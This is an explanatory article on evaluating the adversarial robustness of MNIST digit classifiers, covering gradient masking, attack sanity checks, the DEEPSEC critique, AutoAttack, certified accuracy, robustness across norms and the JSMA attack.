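*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* tested nine defenses, only one of them on MNIST. That defense, Defense-GAN, kept an accuracy of 55% under attack. The paper concludes that the defense's underlying principle offers no protection, but that imperfections in the working version made the theoretically optimal attack fail. The 55% is therefore a poor estimate of the classifier's robustness.

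Masking can also arise by accident. Carlini and colleagues warn that a network trained on images from a weak attack such as FGSM can develop misleading gradients around each image. It then resists FGSM almost perfectly but remains vulnerable to other attacks.

An attack can also stop too early. Suppose PGD attacks the four-pixel classifier without the rounding, starting from the unaltered image, with steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. Each step lowers the score by 0.06. The score is 0.72 after 8 steps and 0.24 after 16, so the classifier still answers "7" both times. The answer changes to "3" only at the 21st step.

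Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. In this example, going from 8 to 16 steps would not change the success rate, although the attack was still making progress. Over a large batch, some images would probably cross the boundary and reveal the problem, but it is safer to plot the loss as well and check that it has levelled off. According to Carlini and colleagues, white-box attacks on colour photographs with a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 steps, yet some cases have needed a million.

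A levelled-off loss shows that the attack has stopped making progress, but not that it has found the worst perturbation. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) ran PGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same 28 by 28 format as the digits. The loss levelled off before the last of the 20 steps. Networks trained on attacked images had similar-looking average loss curves even though their robust accuracy differed substantially. To measure robustness, Durgule ran the attack from three random starting points and kept the worst result for each image.

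The remaining cause is faulty code, such as an attack that uses the wrong label or an optimiser that moves in the wrong direction. Bugs can also make an attack look too strong. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* describes an attack whose code let perturbations reach 160/255, twenty times the intended limit of 8/255. Within the intended limit, the defence kept some of its robustness. Measuring the size of every finished perturbation would have caught this error, but it cannot catch a bug that misdirects the search within the limit.

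### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation is a well-known case in which a low success rate reflected the weakness of the attacks more than the robustness of the classifier. Papernot and colleagues proposed it to protect an ordinary network. The defender first trains a network whose logits are divided by a constant T before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme, and then trains a second network of the same design to reproduce these softened probabilities instead of the plain labels. Initial tests suggested that this cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

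Much of this drop occurs because the computer rounds the attack's gradient to zero. The second network also divides its logits by T during training, so it learns to produce large ones. In use, it skips the division, so its logits are far larger than usual. Suppose that the correct digit's logit leads the runner-up's by 10 in an ordinary network and by 400 in a distilled network with T = 40. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the runner-up's logit equals the runner-up's probability, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.000045, in the ordinary network and about e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁷⁴, in the distilled one. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use cannot represent anything much below 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero, and an attack that uses this loss has no gradient to follow.

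The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the logits directly, so the softmax cannot mask the gradient. Carlini and Wagner reported a 100% success rate against distilled networks, including those trained on MNIST. They also used an ordinary network to make adversarial images that it misclassified with high confidence. These images fooled the distilled network too, even though making them required no gradients from it.

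The jump from 0.5% to 100% somewhat exaggerates the contrast, because the Carlini-Wagner attack doesn't limit the size of the perturbation and so should eventually succeed on any classifier. Its success counts against the defence only if the perturbations are small. Carlini and Wagner also compared their attacks on distilled and ordinary networks, which gives stronger evidence than the success rate alone, and concluded that distillation added little security.

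### Checks that expose a weak attack

Carlini and colleagues propose several checks that compare an attack's results with what a perfect attack would achieve. If the results fail any of these checks, the attack has missed perturbations that exist.

A perfect attack's success rate never falls as the budget grows, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. FGSM's success rate can fall, because FGSM takes one step of the full size and may jump over a region where the classifier errs. A success rate that falls as the budget grows therefore proves that the attack is weak, but its code may still be correct.

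Very large budgets should also defeat every classifier. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so the classifier can be right about at most one of the ten digits. This limits robust accuracy on the MNIST test set to about 11%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other image, and success should reach 100%. For the L2 norm, Carlini and colleagues report that the median distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest image with a different label is less than 9, so a claim that a typical digit withstands larger L2 changes must be wrong.

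These checks still expose errors in published work. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence with a reported accuracy of about 93% at a budget of 0.5. Its accuracy was higher under attack than on unaltered images, which is impossible in a true worst case. The defence failed once its critics corrected a line of code. Its creators then added a component, but changing a second line defeated that version too.

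Other checks compare attacks with each other:

- PGD should do better than FGSM.
- A white-box attack should do better than a black-box attack.
- Random noise should not find errors that a gradient-based attack misses. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying a few hundred thousand random perturbations on each of about a hundred images.

These comparisons should be made image by image, because totals can hide a failure. Suppose that PGD fools a classifier on 700 of 1,000 images, while an attack that can only query the classifier succeeds on 500. PGD has the higher total, as expected, but if it failed on 60 of those 500 images, it missed a perturbation that exists for each of the 60. Carlini and colleagues expect very few such images when the gradient is sound, and advise researchers to look for what those images have in common.

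Running the same code on an undefended network also helps, because a strong attack should succeed there. If the attack fails too, the problem is in the attack or in a part of the network not meant as a defense.

Passing every check does not prove that a classifier is robust. An attack could succeed on every image at ε = 0.5 and still miss many perturbations at ε = 0.1. Query-only attacks can also fail, especially on classifiers that behave randomly, so two attacks may miss the same perturbation. Carlini and colleagues describe their full checklist as neither necessary nor sufficient. *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* argues that there are often thousands of ways to make any fixed attack fail, so the researcher has to study how each defence works and design an attack for it.

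### The DEEPSEC results

Several of these problems occurred together in DEEPSEC, a software platform for comparing attacks and defences. Ling, Ji and colleagues (2019) presented *DEEPSEC* at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading computer security conference. The project's web page, NESA's *A Uniform Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning Models*, lists 16 attacks and 13 defences. A comparison on this scale could have helped other researchers choose which attacks to run.

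Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform*, compared four of its success rates on MNIST with results from other sources:

| Attack | DEEPSEC's success rate | Comparison | Source of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 30.4% | 66% | Carlini's re-implementation, on DEEPSEC's own network |
| JSMA | 76% | 95% | The official implementation in the CleverHans library |
| BIM, ε = 0.3 | 75.6% | 100% | Earlier published results |
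| PGD, ε = 0.3 | 82.4% | 100% | Earlier published results |

BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same as PGD but starts from the original image instead of a random point. The FGSM comparison is the most convincing because both versions attacked the same network. The figures for BIM and PGD come from earlier work on other networks, so the networks could account for part of the difference. Still, a success rate well below 100% for PGD on an undefended digit classifier at ε = 0.3 should have prompted a closer look.

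An unfinished earlier draft of the critique explains how Carlini ruled out a difference between the networks. DEEPSEC and CleverHans used different software frameworks, so he copied DEEPSEC's trained weights into the framework CleverHans used. He confirmed that the two networks gave the same predictions with the same confidence on every training and test image. He then attacked the copy with CleverHans's FGSM and fed the altered images to the original network, which misclassified them at the same rate as the copy. DEEPSEC's FGSM had therefore failed to find images that fooled its own network.

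Carlini also ran DEEPSEC's FGSM code 16 times. The success rate averaged 32.7%, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points. The published 30.4% is within one standard deviation of that average, but 66% is almost five standard deviations above it, so chance cannot explain the gap.

The spread is odd because FGSM, as defined earlier, has no random step. Repeated runs on the same network and images should give identical results, so something else must have varied, such as the choice of images or a part of the network that behaves randomly. Carlini does not identify the source, but he objects that DEEPSEC reported no error bars, although with this much variation many of its comparisons between attacks would not be statistically significant. If two attacks each had a standard deviation of 6.8 points, the difference between single runs would have a standard deviation of about 9.6 points.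 That difference would have to be about 19 points to be significant at the usual 95% level.

DEEPSEC also compared attacks on different sets of images. It first ran each attack on an undefended network and kept only the images that fooled that network. LLC, a one-step attack that aims for the class the classifier considers least likely, succeeded on 134 of 1,000 images. ILLC, which takes many steps towards the same kind of target, succeeded on all 1,000. When DEEPSEC then tested the kept images against a network trained to resist PGD, LLC had a success rate of 39% and ILLC one of 16.3%, which made the simpler attack look more than twice as strong. This comparison used CIFAR-10, according to Carlini's draft, but the same mistake is possible with digits.

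LLC fooled the defended network on about 52 images (39% of 134), while ILLC fooled it on 163 (16.3% of 1,000), about three times as many. DEEPSEC did not report how the defended network would have classified LLC's other 866 images, so this comparison is also incomplete. It still shows that the percentages alone would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion.

Reusing adversarial images from the undefended network also meant that DEEPSEC's results for defended networks measured only how well those images transfer from one network to another. DEEPSEC presented these results as measures of white-box robustness, but an attacker with access to a defended network would attack it directly. Carlini accepts that the results are informative about transfer, but rejects the conclusion that all the defences were "more or less" effective.

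DEEPSEC's summary figures were also flawed because they averaged over attacks in different norms, which amounts to assuming that an attacker picks L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5% of the time. The platform also failed the budget check, because its attacker on MNIST was less likely to succeed at an L∞ budget of 0.6 than at 0.2. Carlini's draft attributes this result to the use of FGSM.

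DEEPSEC also trained one defence incorrectly. Its version of Mądry and colleagues' method used a smaller network, mixed unaltered images into the training, and stopped after 20 passes through the data instead of 83. This version did worse than a simpler kind of training on attacked images, contrary to earlier results. A faulty comparison can therefore underrate a good defence while overrating others.

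Ling and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, so it is hard to know whether they accepted the criticisms or corrected the errors. According to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, the *DEEPSEC* code was last changed on 21 May 2019, within days of the critique, and has 15 open issues. Carlini found significant flaws in all four attacks and the one defence he studied. He did not check the other attacks and defences, so their results are unverified.

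### Measuring how far an attack falls short

A sanity check can expose a weak attack but does not measure how weak it is. One way to measure this is to compare the attack's robustness curve with the best curve that a collection of attacks can produce together. Scionis and colleagues compare the areas under the curves. A strong attack finds errors at small budgets, so its curve drops quickly and the area is small.

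Suppose that a classifier gets five unaltered images right, and that attacks A and B find these L∞ distances:

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The last column gives the best curve available from these attacks, which Scionis and colleagues call the attack frontier. It reaches zero robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3, so all areas run from 0 to 0.3. Attack A's curve is at 100% up to 0.05, at 80% up to 0.1, at 60% up to 0.2 and at 20% up to 0.3. The area under it is

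1 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.17

Each image adds one fifth to the height of the curve until the budget reaches that image's distance, so the area under the curve is the mean of the five distances, with any distance above 0.3, including an infinite one, counted as 0.3. The area is therefore 0.85 / 5 = 0.17 for attack A, 0.90 / 5 = 0.18 for attack B and 0.75 / 5 = 0.15 for the frontier. Unlike a mean over successes, this calculation gives an attack no advantage for failing on hard images.

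The optimality index turns these areas into a score:

Index = (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the attack) / (clean accuracy × ε₀ − area for the frontier)

Here ε₀ is the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. Clean accuracy times ε₀, here 1 × 0.3, is the area that would remain if the attack fooled the classifier on no further images. The index is (0.3 − 0.17) / (0.3 − 0.15), or 0.87, for attack A and (0.3 − 0.18) / (0.3 − 0.15), or 0.80, for attack B. A score of 1 means an attack matches the frontier at every budget. Neither attack does, because A is better on images 1 and 4 and B is better on image 3.

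A high index means only that the attack did well compared with the others in the collection. Suppose a new attack halves every distance in the last column. The frontier then reaches zero at 0.15, with an area of 0.075. Attack A's area up to 0.15 is 0.12. Its index therefore falls from 0.87 to (0.15 − 0.12) / (0.15 − 0.075), or 0.40, although attack A has not changed.

### One attack, two libraries

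AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, applies this kind of score to 102 attacks on nine networks. It counts each computation of the network's output or of a gradient as one query, and gives every attack the same query limit. It also records the best perturbation found at any point in the search, whereas many libraries return only the last one.

Cinà and colleagues found that APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size, had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in the ART library. In the five-image example, where the frontier's area is 0.15, these scores would correspond to areas of about 0.164 and 0.261. A researcher who used the ART version would greatly overestimate the classifier's robustness, though the report would name the same attack either way. Cinà and colleagues often trace such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss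 function. They also found attacks that crashed or mishandled class labels.

Readers therefore can't judge a success rate from the attack's name alone. A report should also state the library and its version, the loss function, the number of steps and the number of restarts. AttackBench used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The 90.9% and 26% figures come from CIFAR-10, so the gap between them could be larger or smaller on digits.

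### Choosing a group of attacks

Since different attacks succeed on different images, Scionis and colleagues look for groups of attacks that together come close to the frontier. Running every attack at full length would take a lot of computation, so their procedure starts with an empty group and repeatedly adds queries wherever they raise the average optimality index most per query. It can add a new attack, extend an existing one, or rerun one from another starting point or towards a particular wrong class.

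They chose the groups on 17 networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each network and norm. The comparison was with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. With 12,000 queries per image, their groups matched or beat it on the following numbers of the 13 test networks:

| Norm | Optimality index over the whole curve | Robust accuracy at AutoAttack's usual budget |
|---|---|---|
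| L1 (the sum of all pixel changes, ignoring sign) | 13 | 10 |
| L2 | 12 | 13 |
| L∞ | 10 | 5 |

The groups' advantage is clearest in the L2 norm, where they lowered measured robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more than AutoAttack did. In the L∞ norm, AutoAttack was ahead by 0.2 points on average at its usual budget, and it used fewer queries. The scores that compare whole curves are also approximate, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time. Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results.

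They also suggest a way to save computation when comparing a new defence with an established one. If the new defence's curve after 4,000 queries is below the established defence's curve after 12,000, the researcher can reject the new defence without running more queries, because they can only lower its curve further. This reliably predicts the outcome of the full test, but it doesn't prove that the established defence is more robust, since a stronger attack might lower that curve too.

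Like AttackBench, these experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet rather than digits. The method would work on MNIST, because it needs only the distance each attack finds for each image, but the best group of attacks might be different. A more serious limitation is that every attack in the collection relies on gradients, so Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the collection cannot faithfully evaluate defences that hide the gradient or include steps such as rounding. They suggest adding black-box attacks, which could find errors that gradient-based attacks miss.

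## How do digit classifiers fare under strong attacks?

An ordinary digit classifier has almost no robustness to L∞ changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, the most common budget in MNIST papers. Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. It classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the single-step FGSM attack. Stronger attacks reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 0.0% in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh trained a network of the same design for that paper, ran several attacks on each of 1,000 test images and kept the worst result for each.

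A budget of 0.3 is also far more than the attacker needs. Schott and colleagues ran several attacks on an ordinary convolutional network and recorded the smallest successful perturbation for each image. The median was 0.08 in the L∞ norm, about 20 of the 255 steps between black and white, and nine of the 784 pixels in the L0 norm.

### Adversarial training

The best-known remedy is to train the network on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small on the images as they are. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the loss small on the worst allowed version of each image:

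minimise over θ: the average over all (x, y) of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

The software alternates between attacking the network, which is the inner maximum, and training it, which is the outer minimisation. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, which keep their correct labels. It attacks each image afresh whenever the image comes up again, because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem guarantees that such an adjustment lowers the worst-case loss if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for these networks, but Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked images fall steadily during training.

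Adversarial training needs a strong attack and a large enough network. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at large perturbation budgets, the network had no robustness to PGD. When they trained very small networks with PGD, the networks gave the same digit for every image, although networks of that size could learn to read unaltered digits well.

With PGD and the larger network, the results at an L∞ budget of 0.3 were as follows:

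| Attack on the PGD-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps, one start | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps, one start | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 starts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts | 89.3% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 starts, computed on a separately trained copy | 95.7% |

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by less than half a point and raised robust accuracy from almost nothing to 89.3%. But accuracy kept falling as the attack got longer, which suggests that 89.3% still somewhat overestimates the model's robustness.

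### AutoAttack

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack to give every defence the same demanding test. AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of them succeeds.

- **APGD-CE** is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with a step size that adjusts itself. It starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the allowed range. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, and then continues from the best image found so far. It takes 100 steps.
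- **Targeted APGD-DLR** runs the same search with a different loss, once towards each of the nine wrong digits.
- **Targeted FAB** is a minimum-norm attack that follows the gradients of the logits, again towards each of the nine wrong digits.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It tries random changes to the image, keeps those that help according to the classifier's scores, and stops after 5,000 queries.

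The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, deals with the rounding problem that made defensive distillation look strong. Its untargeted form is

DLR = −(correct digit's logit − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

If the correct digit has a logit of 12 and the next two have 8 and 4, the loss is −(12 − 8) / (12 − 4), or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 40 leaves the loss at −0.5, so scaling up the logits does not make the gradient vanish. The targeted form has a slightly different denominator but is also unaffected by scaling.

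Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine published MNIST defences, using the whole test set and an L∞ budget of 0.3. The table lists robust accuracy, with six of the networks labelled by the lead author of the paper that proposed them. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training with a different loss.

| Network | Best single gradient attack | Square Attack | AutoAttack | First claimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
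| Trained for certificates | 94.9% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 96.4% |
| Gowal | 93.9% | 92.9% | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| TRADES | 93.6% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Ding | 94.6% | 91.4% | 91.4% | 92.6% |
| Atzmon | 94.2% | 90.9% | 90.9% | 97.4% |
| PGD-trained network from 2017 | 90.6% | 88.6% | 88.5% | 89.6% |
| Jang | 93.6% | 88.0% | 88.0% | 94.6% |
| Wong | 86.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% | 88.8% |
| Taghanaki | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.3% |

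All nine networks did worse than their creators had claimed. Some of the original papers used only part of the test set, which may explain some of the smaller differences but not one network's fall from 64.3% to zero. On that network, APGD-CE left 30.5% of images correctly classified, while targeted APGD-DLR left none.

The network from 2017 held up well by comparison. Three years of new attacks lowered its robust accuracy by about one point. (Croce and Hein's figures for it differ slightly from the original ones, 98.5% clean accuracy instead of 98.8%, presumably because they tested a different copy.)

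Surprisingly, Square Attack did more damage than any gradient attack on every network that kept any robustness, and the other three attacks together added less than 0.2 points to its result. On colour photographs, the gradient attacks usually did better. This does not refute Mądry and colleagues, who conjectured only that no other attack using gradients would do much better than PGD. But testing with gradient attacks alone overestimates the robustness of these digit classifiers, by more than five points in one case.

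AutoAttack is still a common test for new defences. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) used the AutoAttack version for randomised classifiers as the main test of a new defence, though on colour photographs rather than digits.

### Certified accuracy

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A certificate gives a lower bound by proving that no perturbation within the budget changes the classifier's answer. In the four-pixel example, an L∞ perturbation can lower the score of 1.2 by at most 6ε, so at ε = 0.1 we know, without running an attack, that the answer stays "7" for every allowed perturbation.

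For a deep network, a program called a verifier passes a range of possible values through each layer instead of a single number. The simplest version is interval bound propagation (IBP). Its ranges are often too wide because it doesn't track how quantities depend on each other. Suppose a network copies a pixel, subtracts one copy from the other and adds 0.1, so the output is always 0.1. If the pixel can be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6, IBP treats the copies as independent and computes an output range of −0.1 to 0.3, so it cannot rule out a negative score.

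An image without a certificate may therefore still be robust. Certified accuracy is the share of all images that the classifier gets right and the verifier proves robust, so it can never exceed true robust accuracy. Accuracy under attack can never be below it, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports certified and AutoAttack accuracy side by side on this basis:

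certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack can be narrow. For one network in the AutoAttack table, Croce and Hein report a certified accuracy of 93.32% and an accuracy of 93.96% under AutoAttack. Of the 10,000 test images, 9,332 are proven robust, the network misclassifies 604 under attack, and only 64 remain undecided. The robust accuracy of 96.4% first claimed is therefore too high for the full test set. This network was also the most robust of the nine under attack, so training for certificates did not reduce robustness to make the proofs easier.

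More recent work has narrowed the bracket with better verifiers. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) compares a new verifier with α,β-CROWN, an established one, on 300 MNIST images. The networks had trained at a budget of 0.3, and the test used 0.2:

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Certified by α,β-CROWN | Certified by the new verifier | Accuracy under PGD | Images still undecided |
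|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 99.0% | 81.7% | 83.3% | 86.0% | 8 |
| CROWN-IBP | 97.7% | 87.3% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 5 |
| DeepPoly | 98.0% | 86.7% | 88.0% | 90.3% | 7 |
| Dual-WK | 82.0% | 61.0% | 61.7% | 62.7% | 3 |

The new verifier proved two to five more images robust per network. A stronger attack than PGD might settle some of the remaining images by finding adversarial examples. The bounds on robust accuracy apply only to these 300 images, and estimates for the full test set are uncertain by roughly four percentage points. If the budget is in the L∞ norm, as is usual for these training methods, the networks are less robust than the one Croce and Hein tested, which kept over 93% accuracy at a budget of 0.3.

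Progress in certified training on MNIST may have stalled. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) searched for the best trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy at ε = 0.3. IBP and two of its successors, SABR and MTL-IBP, gave very similar results. According to the paper, this is probably because researchers have already tuned these methods to the best that IBP-based training can achieve on this benchmark. If so, a different kind of training might still do better.

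A certificate is also only as reliable as the program that produces it. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a certifier that has been proved correct. It reached about 95.4% on MNIST at ε = 0.3, only 0.3 points below the best result from an unverified program. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) also accounts for rounding in computer arithmetic and reports between 95.2% and 95.4% on all 10,000 test images, so the extra rigour seems to lower the score only slightly.

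These figures should not be compared with the 93.3% above, although they look better. This family of certificates usually measures the budget in the L2 norm, where 0.3 is a much smaller change than in the L∞ norm. An L∞ budget of 0.3 allows changes with an L2 length of up to 8.4.

### Robustness in one norm and weakness in another

The difference between norms matters for attacks as well as certificates. Schott and colleagues attacked several MNIST classifiers in three norms and took the best attack for each image. The classifiers included the PGD-trained network of 2017 and an ordinary network that rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. They also tested their own design, ABS (analysis by synthesis). ABS learns a separate model of each digit's images and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image it is given. A variant, Binary ABS, also rounds the pixels.

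| Network | L∞ budget 0.3 | L2 budget 1.5 | L0 budget 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary with rounding | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| PGD-trained | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary ABS | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The PGD-trained network was the most robust of the five in L∞ but the least robust in L0, where changing four pixels was enough to fool it on a typical image, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Its lead in L∞ depends on the budget. Binary ABS had a larger median distance, 0.44 against 0.34, and would have come out well ahead at a budget of 0.35.

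Robustness to L∞ attacks need not carry over to L2 attacks, which can change individual pixels by more. During training, no pixel changed by more than 0.3. Turning two blank pixels fully white changes each by 1, but the L2 length of that change is only 1.41, within the budget of 1.5. Robustness to L∞ changes of 0.3 guarantees robustness in L2 only up to a length of 0.3, because a longer perturbation could change a single pixel by more than 0.3. Robustness to L2 attacks need not carry over to L∞ attacks either. Tramèr and Boneh trained a network on L2 attacks with a budget of 2, and it kept 71.8% accuracy against those attacks but only 0.4% against L∞ attacks of 0.3.

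Mądry and colleagues originally reported that their network also resisted L2 attacks, with quite good accuracy under PGD even at a budget of 4.5. Schott and colleagues found that, at a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 88% under an L2 attack of the same kind but 37% under the Boundary Attack. The Boundary Attack uses only the classifier's answers. It starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong and moves towards the original while keeping the answer wrong. The median L2 distance fell from above 5 in the original report to 1.4, so most of the apparent L2 robustness was due to gradient masking.

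### Thresholding nearly binary pixels

The network's weights suggest a common cause for its strength in L∞ and its weakness elsewhere. Mądry and colleagues found that the network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter applies a threshold to each pixel, ignoring its neighbours, by multiplying the pixel by a constant, subtracting another constant and replacing negative results with zero. A second network, trained from different random weights, learned the same kind of filter. Tramèr and Boneh also found threshold filters in their PGD-trained network.

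With a threshold of 0.3, the filter outputs max(0, x − 0.3). As with rounding, an L∞ change of 0.3 to a blank pixel has no effect. Since most MNIST pixels are blank, the first layer removes most of the attack. An L0 or L2 attacker can raise the same pixel to 1, which raises the output to 0.7.

The filter also masks the gradient, much as rounding does, because its output is flat for every pixel value below 0.3. Tramèr and Boneh found that the loss around an image resembles a step function. Attacks that need no gradient, such as the Boundary Attack, can cross the flat region and find the step.

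The same flatness may explain why Square Attack did so well on MNIST even in L∞. A grey pixel of 0.2 lies below the threshold, so its gradient is zero, but the network responds if an attacker raises the pixel to 0.5. Random search can find such a change more easily than a gradient-based attack can. Only a few pixels in each image are grey enough for this, which would fit the modest gap on most networks. Nobody appears to have tested this directly, and Tramèr and Boneh note that PGD does not seem to suffer from masking in L∞.

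Thresholding does not account for all of the network's robustness. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and a simple PGD attack fooled it on every test image. This is probably partly because a threshold filter protects blank pixels but not ink. If an attacker lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.7, the filter's output falls from 0.7 to 0.4, and that change reaches the later layers. Rounding removes changes to both blank and ink pixels, and it gave an otherwise ordinary network 64% accuracy in Schott and colleagues' tests. Adversarial training gave 88%, although the median L∞ distance was 0.34 for both. Thresholding therefore seems to explain much of the robustness in L∞, and adversarial training of the later layers seems to explain the rest.

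### Resisting several norms at once

An obvious response is to train on attacks in several norms. Tramèr and Boneh attacked each training image in L∞, L1 (the sum of all pixel changes) and L2, and trained on whichever version had the highest loss. They then tested 1,000 images with budgets of 0.3, 10 and 2 respectively. The last column counts an image as robust only if it withstands all three kinds of attack:

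| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ | L1 | L2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ attacks only | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| L1 attacks only | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| L2 attacks only | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| Worst of the three | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on all three norms helped a lot, but the result is well below the 71.8% that would be possible if one network could match, in each norm, the network trained only on that norm. Tramèr and Boneh attribute part of the shortfall to thresholding. The network learned to resist the L∞ attacks with threshold filters, which masked the gradients that the L1 and L2 attacks rely on. The training images from those two attacks were then too weak to make the network much more robust. Training on gradient-free attacks might avoid this, but it would take much more computation.

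Part of the conflict may be unavoidable. Tramèr and Boneh prove that it is for an artificial task with two labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are each only slightly correlated with it. A small L∞ attack can shift all the weak features at once and reverse their combined evidence, but it can't flip the strong one. An L1 attack of size 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1 but barely changes the sum of the weak ones. For suitable attack budgets, any classifier's error, averaged over the two attacks, is at least 50%, which is no better than always giving the same label.

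Real digits are less extreme, as the 52.4% in the table shows, and Tramèr and Boneh accept that such simple distributions may not be evidence about real data. Binary ABS also did fairly well under all three norms that Schott and colleagues tested, without any adversarial training. Its robustness is less certain, because its design prevents attackers from computing ordinary gradients, which Schott and colleagues concede may give it an unfair advantage. They wrote an attack specifically for ABS and derived a lower bound on the perturbation it can withstand. For the version without rounding, that bound averages 0.69 in L2, while the median distance their attacks found was 2.3, so a better attack might succeed with much smaller changes.

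## Which digits are easiest to turn into which others?

A success rate for a whole batch averages over attacks that differ in difficulty. It may be easy to make a classifier read 1s as 8s and hard to make it read 8s as 1s. To find such differences, researchers attack each image towards all nine wrong digits and sort the results into a 10 by 10 source-target matrix. Each row stands for a true digit and each column for the digit the attacker wants:

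Cell (s, t) = successful attacks from s to t / attempted attacks from s to t

If an attacker tries to turn 1,000 images of a 4 into 9s and succeeds on 990, the cell in row 4 and column 9 is 99%. The diagonal is empty.

An ordinary confusion matrix has the same layout as a source-target matrix but records the classifier's answers on unaltered images. Each image gets one answer, so every row adds up to 100%. In a source-target matrix, all nine cells of a row can be 100%, because each comes from a separate set of attacks on the same images. Results from an untargeted attack are closer to a confusion matrix, because a 4 that ends up as a 9 counts only towards column 9, even if the attacker could also have made it a 3. A perturbation heatmap shows which pixels changed, which neither kind of matrix records.

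A confusion matrix for an accurate digit classifier also contains few errors. Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, trained a small convolutional network that classified 98.46% of the MNIST test images correctly. Its 154 errors average fewer than two for each of the matrix's 90 off-diagonal cells. Attacking the same 10,000 images, with each of the nine other digits as a target, gives about 1,000 results per cell.

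### How JSMA chooses pixels

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) presents source-target matrices for MNIST and the attack that produced them, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA). JSMA changes few pixels, but changes each as much as possible.

The attack starts by computing how each of the classifier's ten scores responds to a slight change in each pixel. The result is a table of 7,840 derivatives, the Jacobian matrix. (FGSM needs only 784, because it follows a single number, the loss.) For a target digit t and a pixel i, let

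aᵢ = the derivative of the target's score with respect to pixel i

bᵢ = the sum of the derivatives of the other nine scores with respect to pixel i

Brightening pixel i helps the attacker if it raises the target's score and lowers the others, so aᵢ should be positive and bᵢ negative. The saliency of the pixel is

S(x, t)[i] = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and aᵢ × |bᵢ| otherwise

The 784 saliencies form a map of the image for one target. For an attack that darkens pixels, both sign conditions are reversed.

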